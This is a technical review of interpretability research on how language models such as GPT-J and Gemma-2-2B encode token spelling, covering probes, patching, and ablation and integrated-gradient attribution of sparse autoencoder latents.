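Itzhak and Levy built a probe called SpellingBee, a small language model that works with letters. It receives a token's embedding from the model under study and predicts the token's spelling one letter at a time. For "cats", it predicts C from the embedding, then A from the embedding and the C, and so on. The embeddings stay fixed while the probe trains. Itzhak and Levy trained each probe on 32,000 tokens, tested it on 1,000 others, and averaged the results over ten such splits.

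Two filters remove tokens related to the test tokens from the training data. The similarity filter removes the 20 nearest neighbours of every test token, and the lemma filter also removes tokens that share a dictionary form with one. As a control, Itzhak and Levy trained the probe on random vectors instead of embeddings. The table gives the percentage of test tokens that the probe spelled without a mistake. RoBERTa is an English model trained to fill in missing words, and AraBERT is an Arabic one.

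| Training data | RoBERTa-Large | GPT-2 Medium | AraBERT-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 31.8 | 32.9 | 40.9 |
| Similarity filter | 18.2 | 17.9 | 21.9 |
| Similarity and lemma filters | 17.7 | 16.5 | 19.5 |
| Random vectors | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The filters cut each score by almost half, so much of the probe's success came from related tokens. The remaining score is still good evidence of spelling information, since one wrong letter makes the whole word count as a failure.

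A low probe score doesn't prove that the embeddings lack spelling information. CharacterBERT builds its word embeddings directly from letters, yet with the filters the probe spelled only 12.9 per cent of its words. By contrast, when Itzhak and Levy trained embeddings specifically to contain spellings, a new probe spelled 93.5 per cent of unseen tokens. Those embeddings had been trained with the same kind of probe, so their format suited it.

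They also started training RoBERTa-Large from such embeddings, to see whether having spelling information in advance would help. After 1,000 training steps, its loss on held-out text was within 0.01 of the loss of a model that had started from random embeddings. The model apparently quickly learns whatever spelling it needs from ordinary text.

### Finding single letters

Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, tested the easier question of whether a token contains a given letter anywhere. They trained one small neural network per letter to predict this from the token's embedding. Half of the examples contained the letter, and tokens with the same dictionary form were kept together in either the training set or the test set. The networks' mean F1 was 93.7 on GPT-J's embeddings, compared with 48.4 on random vectors. It was 84.3 for GPT-2 and 67.6 for GloVe,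 an older collection of word vectors.

The GPT-J figure is probably too high. In Kaushal and Mahowald's breakdown by letter, the vowels A, E, O and U score between 83 and 86. According to the GPT-J study discussed earlier, signed only "MW and JB", the scores for all letters range from about 83 to 94. With four letters at 86 or below and none above 94, the mean can't exceed 92.8. This supports Sato and Sasano's view that the figure is for Z alone. Their lower figure is a better estimate and is still far above chance.

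The position of a letter had little effect on recall, which was 95.2 per cent for a token's first letter and 94.5 per cent for its second, and stayed above chance beyond the tenth. Rare tokens were no harder than common ones, which counts against the idea that the model memorises the spelling of a few frequent words.

### Letter directions in GPT-J

MW and JB replaced the small neural networks with linear probes and got almost the same scores. Much of the letter information in GPT-J's embeddings therefore lies along simple directions.

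GPT-J could hardly use the letter information that the probe found to answer a direct question in a single step. When asked in a few-shot prompt whether a word contains a given letter, such as G in " peace", it tended to answer yes whatever the letter, and it did little better than guessing overall. But it could often spell the same words one letter at a time.

The probes worked much better for first letters. MW and JB compared each token's embedding with the 26 probe vectors and chose the letter whose vector pointed in the most similar direction. This gave the right letter for 98.7 per cent of tokens, including the tokens used to train the probes, while GPT-J, when prompted, was right for 96.7 per cent. The two methods failed mostly on different tokens, so GPT-J is probably not just doing what the probes do.

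To find out whether GPT-J uses these directions, they changed the embedding $e$ of the subject token along the probe vector $w$ for its first letter:

$$e' = e - k\,\frac{e \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w$$

Setting $k = 1$ removes the part of the embedding that lies along $w$, and setting $k = 2$ reverses it. Larger values push the embedding further in the opposite direction. The edited embedding $e'$ then replaces the original in the prompt.

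| $k$ | First letter right by nearest probe vector | First letter right by GPT-J's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 96.7% |
| 1 | 74.4% | 94.5% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 74.8% |

The nearest-vector method often still works at $k = 1$ because the correct letter can still rank first. The similarity to its vector is then exactly zero, but for a token like " Meg" the similarities to the other 25 vectors are all negative.

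GPT-J was much more robust than the nearest-vector method. Changing its answer took a push about four times as large on average, and for " contact" it still answered C at $k = 29$, the largest value in the experiment. GPT-J must therefore have sources of first-letter information other than the probe direction.

The wrong answers suggest that the direction matters. Among 1,052 tokens, the first wrong answer was the token's second letter in 41.7 per cent, its third letter in 24.3 per cent, and a letter not in the token in only 13.7 per cent. If the push had simply destroyed the embedding, the answers would probably have been spread across the alphabet.

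MW and JB also checked whether the model could still define the words. For " hatred", GPT-J's answer changed from H to A at $k = 2$, but it still defined the word correctly at $k = 10$. At $k = 40$, the definition was about a person outside some group. They also got generic definitions like this when they pushed embeddings far enough in random directions, so the effect of a very large push is weak evidence about letters in particular.

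### How spelling gets into the model

Kaushal and Mahowald proposed two sources for this knowledge, one of which is grammar. About 12 per cent of English words contain a Y, but 85 per cent of adverbs do, so if a model represents " quickly" as an adverb, that is evidence that the token contains a Y. Probes given only grammatical categories and name types reached a mean F1 of 61.2, against 49.7 for the control. Grammar therefore explains only a small part of what the probes find in the full embeddings.

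The other source is variation in how the tokenizer splits a word. In GPT-J's vocabulary, " dictionary" is one token, while "dictionary" without the space becomes "d" and "ictionary". A model that has learned spelling can relate these forms, including misspellings absent from its training data. To test this, Kaushal and Mahowald trained simple word vectors on text with some words split in unusual ways. Splitting 5 per cent of the words at random raised the letter score from 63.2 to 66.0, but splitting half lowered it to 62.3, perhaps because each token then occurred less often.

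*The “spelling miracle”*, a post on GPT-3's ability to spell, points out that this explains why spelling would be useful to the model but not how the model learns to spell during training. The post suggests that GPT-3 may have learned some spellings from words written out letter by letter, then worked out others from alphabetical lists and rhymes. This is a guess, but GPT-3's common misspellings fit it, since they often get the beginning and end of the word right.

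Sato and Sasano tested possible sources of this knowledge more directly by changing the training text. They trained a small model, nanoGPT, on several versions of the same web text and measured how accurately probes could detect a token's letters from its embedding. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy.

| Training text | Ordinary tokenizer | Whole words as tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66.7% | 61.2% |
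| Each vocabulary entry always replaced by the same random string | 53.8% | 50.0% |
| Every letter replaced at random each time | 58.2% | 50.0% |

With whole words as tokens, the model learned nothing about letters once spelling had no connection with meaning or grammar. With an ordinary tokenizer, it still learned something about the letters in its tokens when spelling was random, so the tokenizer itself must provide evidence about spelling.

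The evidence comes from the order in which the tokenizer joins letters. If it joins B and C before C and D, it might split " abcd" into " a" and "bcd". If it joins C and D first, it might produce " ab" and "cd". A model that predicts the next token can learn such patterns. Sato and Sasano confirmed this in their experiment with random text and tokens of up to three letters. When they swapped the tokens at random for others of the same length, accuracy fell from 62.4 per cent to 50.1.

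English spelling also gives evidence about a token's letters, because the preceding token limits what can come next. For example, "tch" usually follows a short vowel. To separate the effect of spelling from that of the tokenizer's priorities, researchers cut every word of ordinary text into three-letter pieces. Probes reached 80.3 per cent on pieces from later in a word, but only 50.1 per cent on pieces from the start.

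Meaning and word endings each accounted for a few percentage points of accuracy. Words such as "slip", "slide" and "slope" share both letters and meaning. In the whole-word experiments, keeping words with the same letter pair on the same side of the split lowered accuracy from 61.2 per cent to between 57 and 58 per cent. Removing endings such as "-ly" and "-ed" from the training text had a similar effect.

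These experiments used small models, and the training text may have included word lists and spelling rules. They also leave much of GPT-J's knowledge unexplained, since GPT-J was 17 points more accurate than nanoGPT on the same test with token lengths matched.

### Why first letters are different

Models name the first letter of a word more reliably than any other. That letter should be hard to learn if tokenization were the main source of difficulty, since no earlier piece of the word gives a clue to it. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) had four models of about seven billion parameters spell lower-case tokens of at least five letters. All four got the first letter right more than 94 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell at later positions, though it was still above 70 per cent for the fifth letter.

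They then trained separate probes to predict each of the first five letters from the embedding. For Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy was above 80 per cent for the first letter and fell steadily with each later letter. For the fourth model, Amber 6.7B, accuracy was much lower even for the first letter, although the model usually gave that letter correctly when prompted. Low probe accuracy on the embeddings therefore doesn't mean that the whole model lacks the information.

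Kaushal and Mahowald did not find this steady fall between the first and second letters, where their results were almost the same. This may be because their probes only had to detect that "token" contains a K, while Hiraoka and Inui's had to place the K third. The models differ too, but embeddings plausibly contain a good deal of information about which letters a token has and less about their order.

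The first letter may be easier to predict partly because its position is the same in every word. The plural S is the fifth letter of "books" and the seventh of "stories", so knowing that a word is plural is little help in predicting its fifth letter. Alphabetical lists would also favour first letters, but Kaushal and Mahowald doubted that they were the main cause, because recall for the first letter was only slightly higher than for the second.

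When a model spells a whole word, it can also predict the later letters partly from the ones it has already written. In Llama 3 8B, Hiraoka and Inui ablated the 100 neurons with the highest attribution scores for each letter position. Accuracy fell only modestly when they ablated the neurons for the first two letters, and much more when they ablated those for later letters. They concluded that the early letters come mainly from the embedding and the later ones from context. Another possibility is that more neurons contribute to the first letter, so losing 100 matters less, and they did find more neurons specific to that position than to any other.

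Because of these differences, a result for first letters may not hold for the third or fourth.

The two studies' results also differ on whether letter information is encoded linearly. Hiraoka and Inui used small neural networks because linear probes had failed to extract letters from their models' embeddings, whereas linear probes worked very well on GPT-J. GPT-J may be unusual, since it had the highest letter scores in the comparisons by Kaushal and Mahowald and by Sato and Sasano. The GPT-J test also included short tokens and tokens from the training data, which probably made it easier. Anyone using a linear probe as a reference for an SAE should first check that the probe works on unseen tokens at the layer in question.

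### How the letter reaches the answer

Hiraoka and Inui also trained probes on every layer's output at the position just before the letter to be predicted. For the first letter, that position is the colon after the word. In each model, the probes' accuracy rose sharply at some later layer, which they call the breakthrough. In Llama 3 8B, the breakthrough came a little less than halfway through the network.

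They take this as evidence that the middle and upper layers reconstruct the spelling. However, the letter could already have been fully encoded at the word's position and only copied to the colon at the breakthrough. In three of the four models, the breakthrough came at the layer where attention to the word was highest, as one would expect if the model were copying. Probing both positions at every layer would help distinguish reconstruction from copying.

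Chanin and colleagues addressed the same question in Gemma-2-2B with a patching experiment. In this kind of experiment, researchers typically run the model on two prompts that differ only in the subject token, such as " dog" and " cat". They then copy the activation at one layer and position from the second run into the first and measure how far the answer moves from D towards C. If copying changes the answer at the word in early layers but only at the final colon in later ones, information about the letter must have moved from the word to the colon in between. In Gemma-2-2B, this change came at around layer 18 of 26.

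It is unclear whether they actually replaced the activations. The text of the paper calls the experiment activation patching, which would mean that they did. The caption of the figure calls it attribution patching, which estimates the result from a gradient:

$$\Delta m \approx (a_{\text{new}} - a_{\text{old}}) \cdot \nabla_a m$$

Here $a_{\text{old}}$ is the original activation, $a_{\text{new}}$ is the one that would replace it, and $m$ is the score for the answer. The paper does not make clear which method it used. The choice probably makes little difference to the approximate layer, since ablations at the word also stop having much effect at about that depth. But attribution patching is itself an attribution method, so anyone using the result to check another such method should repeat the experiment with real replacements.

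Tests should use many words, because the published figure shows a single prompt. The layer at which letter information moves might be different for rare tokens or for other letters. A method tested at layer 17 could then look worse on some words only because the information about their letters had already moved.

### Using a probe direction as a reference

In much of the work on SAEs and first letters, latents are judged by how well they match the probe direction. But a probe may decode a letter that the model doesn't use. For example, a probe might still find the D at the " dog" token in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, although the model has already copied the letter to the colon by then.

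Better controls on the probe, such as random vectors and the lemma filter, make it more certain that the letter is in the activation, but they don't test what the model does with it.

That requires intervening on the direction itself. The simplest intervention is to remove the direction and see whether the letter margin falls, but this test can miss a direction that affects the model's answers. GPT-J still gave the right letter for 94.5 per cent of tokens after the removal, although larger changes along the same direction did alter its answers.

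A more informative test is to swap letters by removing the D component from the activation at " dog", adding a typical T component, and checking whether the model now answers T. Chanin and colleagues did something similar with SAE latents in Gemma-2-2B, setting the true letter's latent to zero and giving another letter's latent its average value on words that begin with that letter. With the best SAEs in layers 7 to 9, this moved much of the probability to the new letter on average, but the answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. When they removed the probe direction from a single latent, that latent no longer had a significant effect on the answer.

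A swap needs its own controls. An equally large change in a random direction should not make the model answer T, and the model should still be able to define "dog" after the swap. If both conditions hold, the swap is good evidence that the model uses the direction being tested at that layer for that prompt.

Even then, the probe's direction may not be the only one the model uses. Researchers can look for others by removing the first direction from all the activations and training a new probe on what remains. If the letter can still be predicted with the new probe, the first direction captured only part of the first-letter information. An SAE latent could then carry first-letter information but appear to match the letter badly, because it was compared with only one of the directions involved.

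## Measuring the effect of one feature on the answer

A probe can locate the letter in an activation, but it doesn't show which of an SAE's latents the answer depends on. Researchers can find out by removing the latents one at a time. Chanin and colleagues did this for first letters, following Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), whose *Sparse Feature Circuits* used SAE latents to explain how a small model makes verbs agree with their subjects.

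### Ablating one latent

For the word "dog", the procedure has these steps:

1. Run the few-shot prompt as far as the SAE's layer and encode the activation at " dog" as latent values.
2. Replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction plus the reconstruction error, so that the model's output stays the same.
3. Run the remaining layers and record the letter margin, which is the correct letter's logit minus the average of the other 25.
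4. Set one latent at " dog" to zero, leaving the other latents and the error as they are.
5. Run the remaining layers again and record the new margin.
6. Subtract the new margin from the old one.
7. Restore the latent and repeat from step 4 with the next one.

The difference in step 6 is the latent's ablation effect:

$$E_j = m_{\text{before}} - m_{\text{after}}$$

In the earlier invented example, the margin for "dog" was 9.64. If ablating a latent lowers the logit of " D" from 14 to 8 and leaves the other letters unchanged, the margin falls to 3.64, so the effect is 6. The probability of " D" falls by a factor of about 400 (e^6) relative to each of the other letters.

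All effects here are the old value minus the new one, so a positive effect means the latent supports the correct letter, and a negative one means it works against it. Other publications may reverse the signs. Marks and colleagues subtract the old value from the new one, so a helpful latent gets a negative number. Chanin and colleagues do the same in their main text, but their algorithm subtracts the new value from the old.

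Setting a latent to zero has no effect if it is already zero, so only the active latents need a run. In an SAE with an L0 of 59, that is 59 runs for an average token, plus one for the original margin.

Instead of setting a latent to zero, one can give it the value it has on another prompt. Marks and colleagues mostly do this, using pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". For letters, the two words could be "dog" and "cat". A latent for animals would have similar values on both, so replacing one value with the other would hardly change the answer. Setting the latent to zero would also reveal any influence it has on both words. Marks and colleagues use zero where they have only single inputs, and Chanin and colleagues use it for letters. Zero is a reasonable choice for SAE latents, since most of them are at zero on most tokens.

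### Adding back the reconstruction error

An SAE never reconstructs activations perfectly. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a six-layer model, and the reconstruction error accounted for 1 to 15 per cent of the variance in the activations. Replacing the residual stream with the reconstruction alone raised the model's loss by 0.24 to 0.58, depending on the layer. In a letter experiment, the same replacement could lower the margin before any latent is ablated.

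To avoid this, they add the error $\epsilon$ back to the reconstruction:

$$a = \sum_i f_i\,d_i + b_{dec} + \epsilon$$

Here $f_i$ is the value of latent $i$ and $d_i$ is its decoder column. The sum equals the original activation exactly, so inserting the SAE changes nothing. Setting latent $j$ to zero then gives

$$a' = a - f_j\,d_j$$

Ablating a latent therefore means subtracting one vector from the model's own activation.

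The error must keep its original value during the ablation. If a program recalculated it as the original activation minus the new reconstruction, the new error would include the vector that the ablation removed. The new reconstruction and error would still add up to $a$, and every latent would appear to have no effect.

Some of the information about the letter may be in the error, so Marks and colleagues measured the effects of both the error and the latents. They noticed that with better SAEs, less of the total effect came from the errors, and suggested that this could measure SAE quality. Chanin and colleagues' procedure ablates only latents. If the model answered correctly but every latent on a word had a small effect, zeroing the error would help show whether the SAE had failed to capture the letter or had spread it over many latents.

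### Estimating the effect from a gradient

The main drawback of ablation is the amount of compute it takes. With 59 active latents per word, ablating them one at a time across 1,000 words takes about 60,000 runs. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* describes the same problem for activation patching, which needs a separate forward pass for every activation it tests.

The simplest estimate multiplies the latent's value by the gradient of the margin:

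$$G_j = f_j\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_j} = f_j\,(\nabla_a m \cdot d_j)$$

This takes little compute, as the second form shows. One forward and one backward pass give $\nabla_a m$, the gradient of $m$ with respect to the whole activation. Each latent then requires only a dot product with its decoder column.

The estimate assumes that the margin would keep falling at its current rate until the latent reached zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a small example in which this goes wrong. The output is

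$$F(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

As $x$ increases from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. Suppose $x$ is a latent with the value 2. Ablating it lowers the output from 1 to 0, so its effect is 1. But the function is flat at 2, so the gradient is zero and the estimated effect is zero.

Something similar could happen in a language model if the activation contained more of the D direction than the later layers needed. Reducing it slightly would then leave the answer unchanged, but removing it completely would change the answer.

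### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients to deal with such cases. Instead of using the gradient only at the actual activation, the method averages it along a straight path from a baseline. With zero as the baseline for the latents, the formula is

$$I_j = f_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial f_j}(\alpha f)\,d\alpha$$

where $f$ is the list of all latent values and $\alpha$ scales them from zero to their actual size. In practice, a program averages the gradient at a few points along the path.

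In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying that average by the latent's value gives the correct effect.

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | F(2) − F(0) | 1 |
| Activation times gradient | 2 × 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 × 0.5 | 1 |

This agreement is expected because integrated gradients always add up to the difference between the output at the actual values and the output at the baseline, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. If only one latent changes, its score must therefore equal its ablation effect, apart from the error from averaging over a few points.

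However, the method saves time only when all the latents move along the same path, so that each gradient calculation covers all of them. Using it on one latent at a time would replace a single run with several gradient calculations. With ten points on the path, 1,000 words take 10,000 forward and 10,000 backward passes instead of about 60,000 forward passes. Because a backward pass is slower than a forward pass, the saving is moderate for an SAE with an L0 of 59, but it is larger for less sparse SAEs.

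On a shared path, a latent's score can differ from its ablation effect. Suppose the output is $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that integrated gradients attribute the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, because it is the smaller value everywhere on the path. Ablating either latent lowers the output from 1 to 0, so both have an ablation effect of 1.

Ablating a single latent can understate its effect when another latent duplicates it. If the output is $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ and both latents have the value 1, ablating either one changes nothing because the other is sufficient. Integrated gradients give each a score of 0.5. An experimenter who relied on single ablations would conclude that neither latent mattered. In letter tasks, a latent can therefore contain information about the letter even if ablating it has little effect. Ablating pairs of latents,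 or all the suspected letter latents together, would help reveal such duplicates.

### How accurate the estimates are

Marks and colleagues compared both estimates with exact effects on 30 inputs from a verb agreement task. The simple gradient was usually accurate, but it sometimes underestimated the effects, especially in the first feed-forward layer and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients with ten points were clearly better there, so the researchers used them for their main experiments.

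This matters for first-letter tasks because ablations in Gemma-2-2B only work before information about the letter leaves the word's token, at around layer 18. Integrated gradients are therefore the safer choice, although the comparison comes from a much smaller model and a different task. The comparison is worth repeating on a few hundred words in Gemma-2-2B, where exact ablations are practical.

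The formula in Marks and colleagues' paper sums the gradients at the ten points without dividing by ten. Code that follows it literally will rank the latents correctly but make every score ten times too large, which matters if a later step compares the scores with a fixed threshold.

The reconstruction error causes the other problem. If the program computes it as $a - \hat{a}$ and treats it as an ordinary variable, any change a latent makes to $\hat{a}$ causes an equal and opposite change in the error. The two changes cancel, so the gradient for every latent is zero. Marks and colleagues prevent this by treating the error as a constant when they calculate the latents' gradients.

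In lasr-spelling, the function calculate_individual_feature_ablations() ablates each active latent on a prompt and measures the change in a chosen score, such as the letter margin. The functions calculate_feature_attribution() and calculate_integrated_gradient_attribution_patching() estimate this change. Both kinds of experiment use apply_saes_and_run(), which inserts the SAEs into the model and can record gradients. A sensible way to combine ablation and attribution is to rank the latents with integrated gradients and then ablate the few with the highest scores.

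### Effects on the output and on later latents

Marks and colleagues wanted to explain whole computations, so they inserted SAEs throughout the model and estimated the effects of latents on one another as well as on the output. They called the network of latents and errors a sparse feature circuit. For verb agreement in Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 of these components accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) also uses these estimates, with SAEs from Gemma Scope, the collection that supplied the SAEs for the letter experiments.

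The first-letter experiments measure only a latent's effect on the output, which is the simpler part of this method. Tracing a letter through latents in several layers would be more informative, but the estimates are less reliable for that. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested these estimates on TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring latents and set the rest to zero. In five public pairs of SAEs from neighbouring layers, zeroing one latent changed which latents the next SAE selected in 74 to 89 per cent of cases.

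The usual gradient estimate misses these changes because it holds fixed the set of latents that the next SAE selects. A latent just below the cutoff has a value of zero, but a small increase in its score can make its value jump almost to the cutoff. On one pair of SAEs, the median error of the usual estimate was 0.739, on a scale where 0 is exact and predicting no change scores 1. When Li used the gradient to predict every latent's score and then applied the selection rule again, the median error fell to 0.121.

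However, the corrected values were worse at predicting how the ablation would change the model's choice of verb form. The latents that entered or left the selection implied a larger change in the activation than actually occurred. Describing an SAE's latents more accurately can therefore make predictions of the model's output less accurate. For letter tasks, this is a good reason to pass the change through the model's own layers and measure its effect on the letter margin directly, rather than through a second SAE.

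### The word " short"

The best-known result of this method concerns the token " short". Latent 6510, in a layer 3 Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, appears to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. In a sample prompt containing a series of these words, it activated on all of them except " short".

To find out which latent supplied the S instead, Chanin and colleagues ablated the latents active on " short". Latent 1085 had an effect of more than 6, and every other latent's effect was well below 0.5. Judging by the examples that activate it most strongly, latent 1085 detects the word "short", including variants such as "SHORT".

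The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe direction for S. This is more than chance would typically produce, since two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, positive or negative. It is about a fifth of the cosine for latent 6510, so that cosine must be around 0.6.

Latent 1085 makes up for its weaker alignment by being more active. Its value on " short" is about five times that of latent 6510, presumably on the other S words, since latent 6510 is at zero on " short". A latent's contribution to the S direction is its value times its cosine with the probe, if the decoder columns have length 1. The activation values in this table are invented to match the reported ratio:

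| Latent | Active on | Value | Cosine with S probe | Contribution to S direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6510 | most S words | 10 | 0.60 | 6 |
| 1085 | " short" | 50 | 0.12 | 6 |

Both latents add the same amount of the S direction to the activation. Later layers receive only the sum of all the latents' vectors and the error, so their output doesn't depend on which latent supplied the S direction.

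The S direction still accounts for only about 1.4 per cent of the squared length of latent 1085's direction (the squared cosine is 0.0144). The rest presumably represents the meaning of "short" and other properties of the word. Someone who interpreted the latent from its examples would label it "short", which would fairly describe nearly all of it.

The S direction is a small part of the latent, so the latent's large ablation effect might have come from the other 98.6 per cent. To test this, Chanin and colleagues removed the S component from the latent's direction $d$, using the same kind of projection as in the GPT-J experiment at $k = 1$. When they ablated the latent with the new direction $d'$, the effect was no longer significant. The small component along the probe direction was therefore responsible for the effect on the answer.

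This experiment also helps rule out general damage to the activation as the cause of the fall in the letter margin. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that removing part of an image may lower a network's score because the result looks unlike anything in the training data. Ablating a very active latent might similarly produce an activation the model never encounters in normal use. But $d'$ is more than 99 per cent as long as $d$, so ablating it changes the activation by almost as much. If general damage were the cause, ablating $d'$ should also have lowered the margin to some extent.

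One could strengthen the case by doing the reverse, subtracting only the S component from the activation and leaving the rest of latent 1085 in place. The margin should then fall by about 6.

### What the attribution shows

An attribution method that ranks latent 1085 first for " short" is correct. Ablation confirms that this latent supplies the letter in this SAE's description of the activation. A test that used latent 6510 as the right answer because of its label would wrongly count the result as an error.

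The activation at " short" contains the same S direction that the probe finds in other S words, and the answer depends on it. But the SAE divides up the activations differently, so the top latent for " short" may be "the word short" while the top latent for most other S words is "starts with S". Someone who uses these labels to explain the model could wrongly conclude that it treats " short" as a special case, perhaps because it has memorised that this word begins with S, and uses a general S feature only for the others.

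Chanin and colleagues write that latent 1085 is causally responsible for the model knowing the first letter of " short". This could mislead readers, because the latent isn't a part of Gemma-2-2B. The model has one activation vector at that position, and a different SAE could divide the same vector differently. The ablation shows that the model uses some part of the vector that latent 1085 adds, and the projection experiment shows that this part is the S direction.

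Someone who monitored only latent 6510 would make a different mistake and conclude that the model had no information about the S in " short". Checking each latent's cosine similarity with the probe direction would prevent both errors, but training the probe requires labelled examples.

Latents for individual words may be more common in early layers. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) examined 3.9 million SAE latents in six models and found that, in Gemma, latents that activate on only one vocabulary entry are concentrated in layers 0 to 4. Latent 1085 activates on several variants of "short", but it is also in one of these layers. Results for layer 3 might therefore not be typical of layer 12.

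### Replacing one letter with another

Ablation shows whether the answer gets worse without a latent. Chanin and colleagues' letter swap tests whether editing latents can make the model give a specific wrong letter. For each word, they picked the new letter at random and edited the latents that best matched the probes for the old and new letters.

If the word is "dog", the new letter is T, and the T latent is initially inactive, the edited activation is

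$$a' = a - f_D\,d_D + \bar{f}_T\,d_T$$

where $\bar{f}_T$ is the T latent's average value on T words. Chanin and colleagues measured how much the probability of the correct letter fell and how much that of the new letter rose. This is a more demanding test than ablation. Damage to the activation could make the model less confident in D, but it would be unlikely to make it answer T in particular.

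The test covered layers 0 to 9, using narrower SAEs with about 16,000 latents and wider ones with about 65,000. It worked best in layers 7 to 9 with an L0 between 75 and 150, and the narrower SAEs did better than the wider ones. The letter latents in the more successful SAEs also tended to have higher F1 scores for detecting their letters.

The edit failed on some words even with the best SAEs. Chanin and colleagues compared 100 tokens for each original letter in two of the layer 7 SAEs and found that success also depended on which letters were involved.

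The " short" case suggests one reason for the failures. If an experimenter tried to change its S to a T in the layer 3 SAE, setting latent 6510 to zero would do nothing, because it is already zero. Latent 1085 would still supply the S direction. The edit would add T without removing S, and the model might well still answer S.

Another possible reason is that the edit adds the same amount of the new letter to every word. A word whose activation contains an unusually strong D direction might need more T than average to change the answer. The model may also have other information about the letter that the edit does not change, as GPT-J did when researchers removed its first-letter directions. This could explain why the edit works less well in the earliest layers, because more layers remain afterward that could restore the original letter.

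Using probabilities likely makes the results look more uneven than they are. Suppose the logit of " D" is 10 higher than that of " T", and consider only these two answers. An edit that lowers the difference by 8 leaves D ahead by 2, with a probability of 88 per cent. An edit that lowers it by 12 puts T ahead by 2, with the same probability. The second edit is only one and a half times as strong, but it alone looks like a success. Reporting the change in the logit difference for each word would show the size of the effect.

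It would also help to separate the words where the old letter's latent was active before the edit from those where it was inactive. If most failures were on words where it was inactive, the main problem would be that the SAE had assigned the letter to other latents. If the edit failed just as often when the latent was active, it would be more likely that the edit added too little of the new letter or that the model had other sources for the old one.

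## Why a first-letter feature misses some words

A letter swap can remove the old letter only if that letter's latent is active, and on many words it isn't. Chanin and colleagues measured how often letter latents miss by testing them as classifiers in all the Gemma Scope residual stream SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. In each SAE, they picked the latent for each letter whose encoder direction was most similar to the letter's probe direction. Usually one or two latents stood out clearly. The results were nearly the same when they picked the latents with a k-sparse probe, which is limited to k latents (here one).

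A latent counts as saying "yes" to a token when its value is above zero. Suppose a test set has 1,000 tokens, of which 100 begin with S. These invented latents show how precision and recall can differ:

| Latent | Active on | S tokens among them | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 80 | 72 | 90% | 72% | 0.80 |
| Too narrow | 42 | 40 | 95% | 40% | 0.56 |
| Too broad | 225 | 90 | 40% | 90% | 0.55 |

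The balanced latent has about the same F1 as latent 6510, the S latent that misses " short". The other two latents, one narrow and one broad, have nearly equal F1 scores. Nearly all the tokens that activate the narrow latent begin with S, but it misses 60 S tokens. The broad latent misses only 10 S tokens but is also active on 135 tokens that begin with other letters.

No SAE in the comparison did as well as the linear probe. This is not surprising, because the probe trains on labelled examples and can use every dimension of the activation.

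The kind of error depended on L0, the average number of active latents per token. In SAEs with a low L0, letter latents had high precision and low recall, like the narrow latent in the table. In SAEs with a high L0, the reverse was true. This is probably because an SAE with few active latents per token has to use them where they reduce the reconstruction error most, and on many tokens that does not include representing the first letter. With more active latents, the letter latent can also be weakly active on tokens where it contributes little.

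If a latent is too broad, raising the cutoff above zero may remove many of its weak false positives, but no cutoff can recover a token on which the latent is exactly zero.

The mean F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12, and 50 to 100 in layers 13 to 25. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these ranges as optimal, because the best L0 differs between letters. The sparsest SAEs did best for rare letters such as Z, while an L0 of around 30 to 50 was best for some others. The best L0 also depends on the purpose, since in the early layers the best SAEs for letter swaps were less sparse than the best ones for classification.

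### Upper-case and lower-case L

One harmless reason for a miss is that the SAE has divided the letter between two latents. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) called this feature splitting in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They trained SAEs of different widths on a one-layer model and found that wider SAEs often replaced one general latent with several more specific ones, such as separate latents for different kinds of strings in base64, a format for writing binary data as text.

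In the layer 0 Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 105, two latents match the probe for L. Latent 7112 is active on tokens that begin with a lower-case L, and latent 7657 on tokens that begin with a capital L, such as those at the start of "LIFT" and "Louise". Each misses many L tokens, but they divide the tokens by letter case, which people can easily interpret, and someone who finds both latents can still account for the letter. For some purposes, separate latents for capital and lower-case L might even be more useful than one for both.

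To detect splitting automatically, Chanin and colleagues used k-sparse probes in these steps:

1. Train a linear probe for the letter on all the SAE's latents, with an L1 penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero.
2. Rank the latents by the size of their weights.
3. Train an ordinary probe on the top latent alone, then on the top two, and so on up to 15.
4. Count an added latent as part of a split if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.

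For L, adding the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, and each later one added less than 0.01. For N, no added latent raised it by as much as 0.01. Chanin and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.03 after looking at cases like these, and say that any value from 0.01 to 0.05 separates them well. By this test, splitting was more common in sparser SAEs.

The test result depends on how many tokens the added latent covers. Suppose two latents have perfect precision and together cover every L token. If the first one alone has recall $r$, its F1 is $2r/(1+r)$, so a rise of 0.08 means it already covered about 85 per cent of the tokens. A rise of 0.03 corresponds to about 94 per cent, so a second latent that covers less than about 6 per cent of a letter's tokens would not count as a split, however easy it was to interpret.

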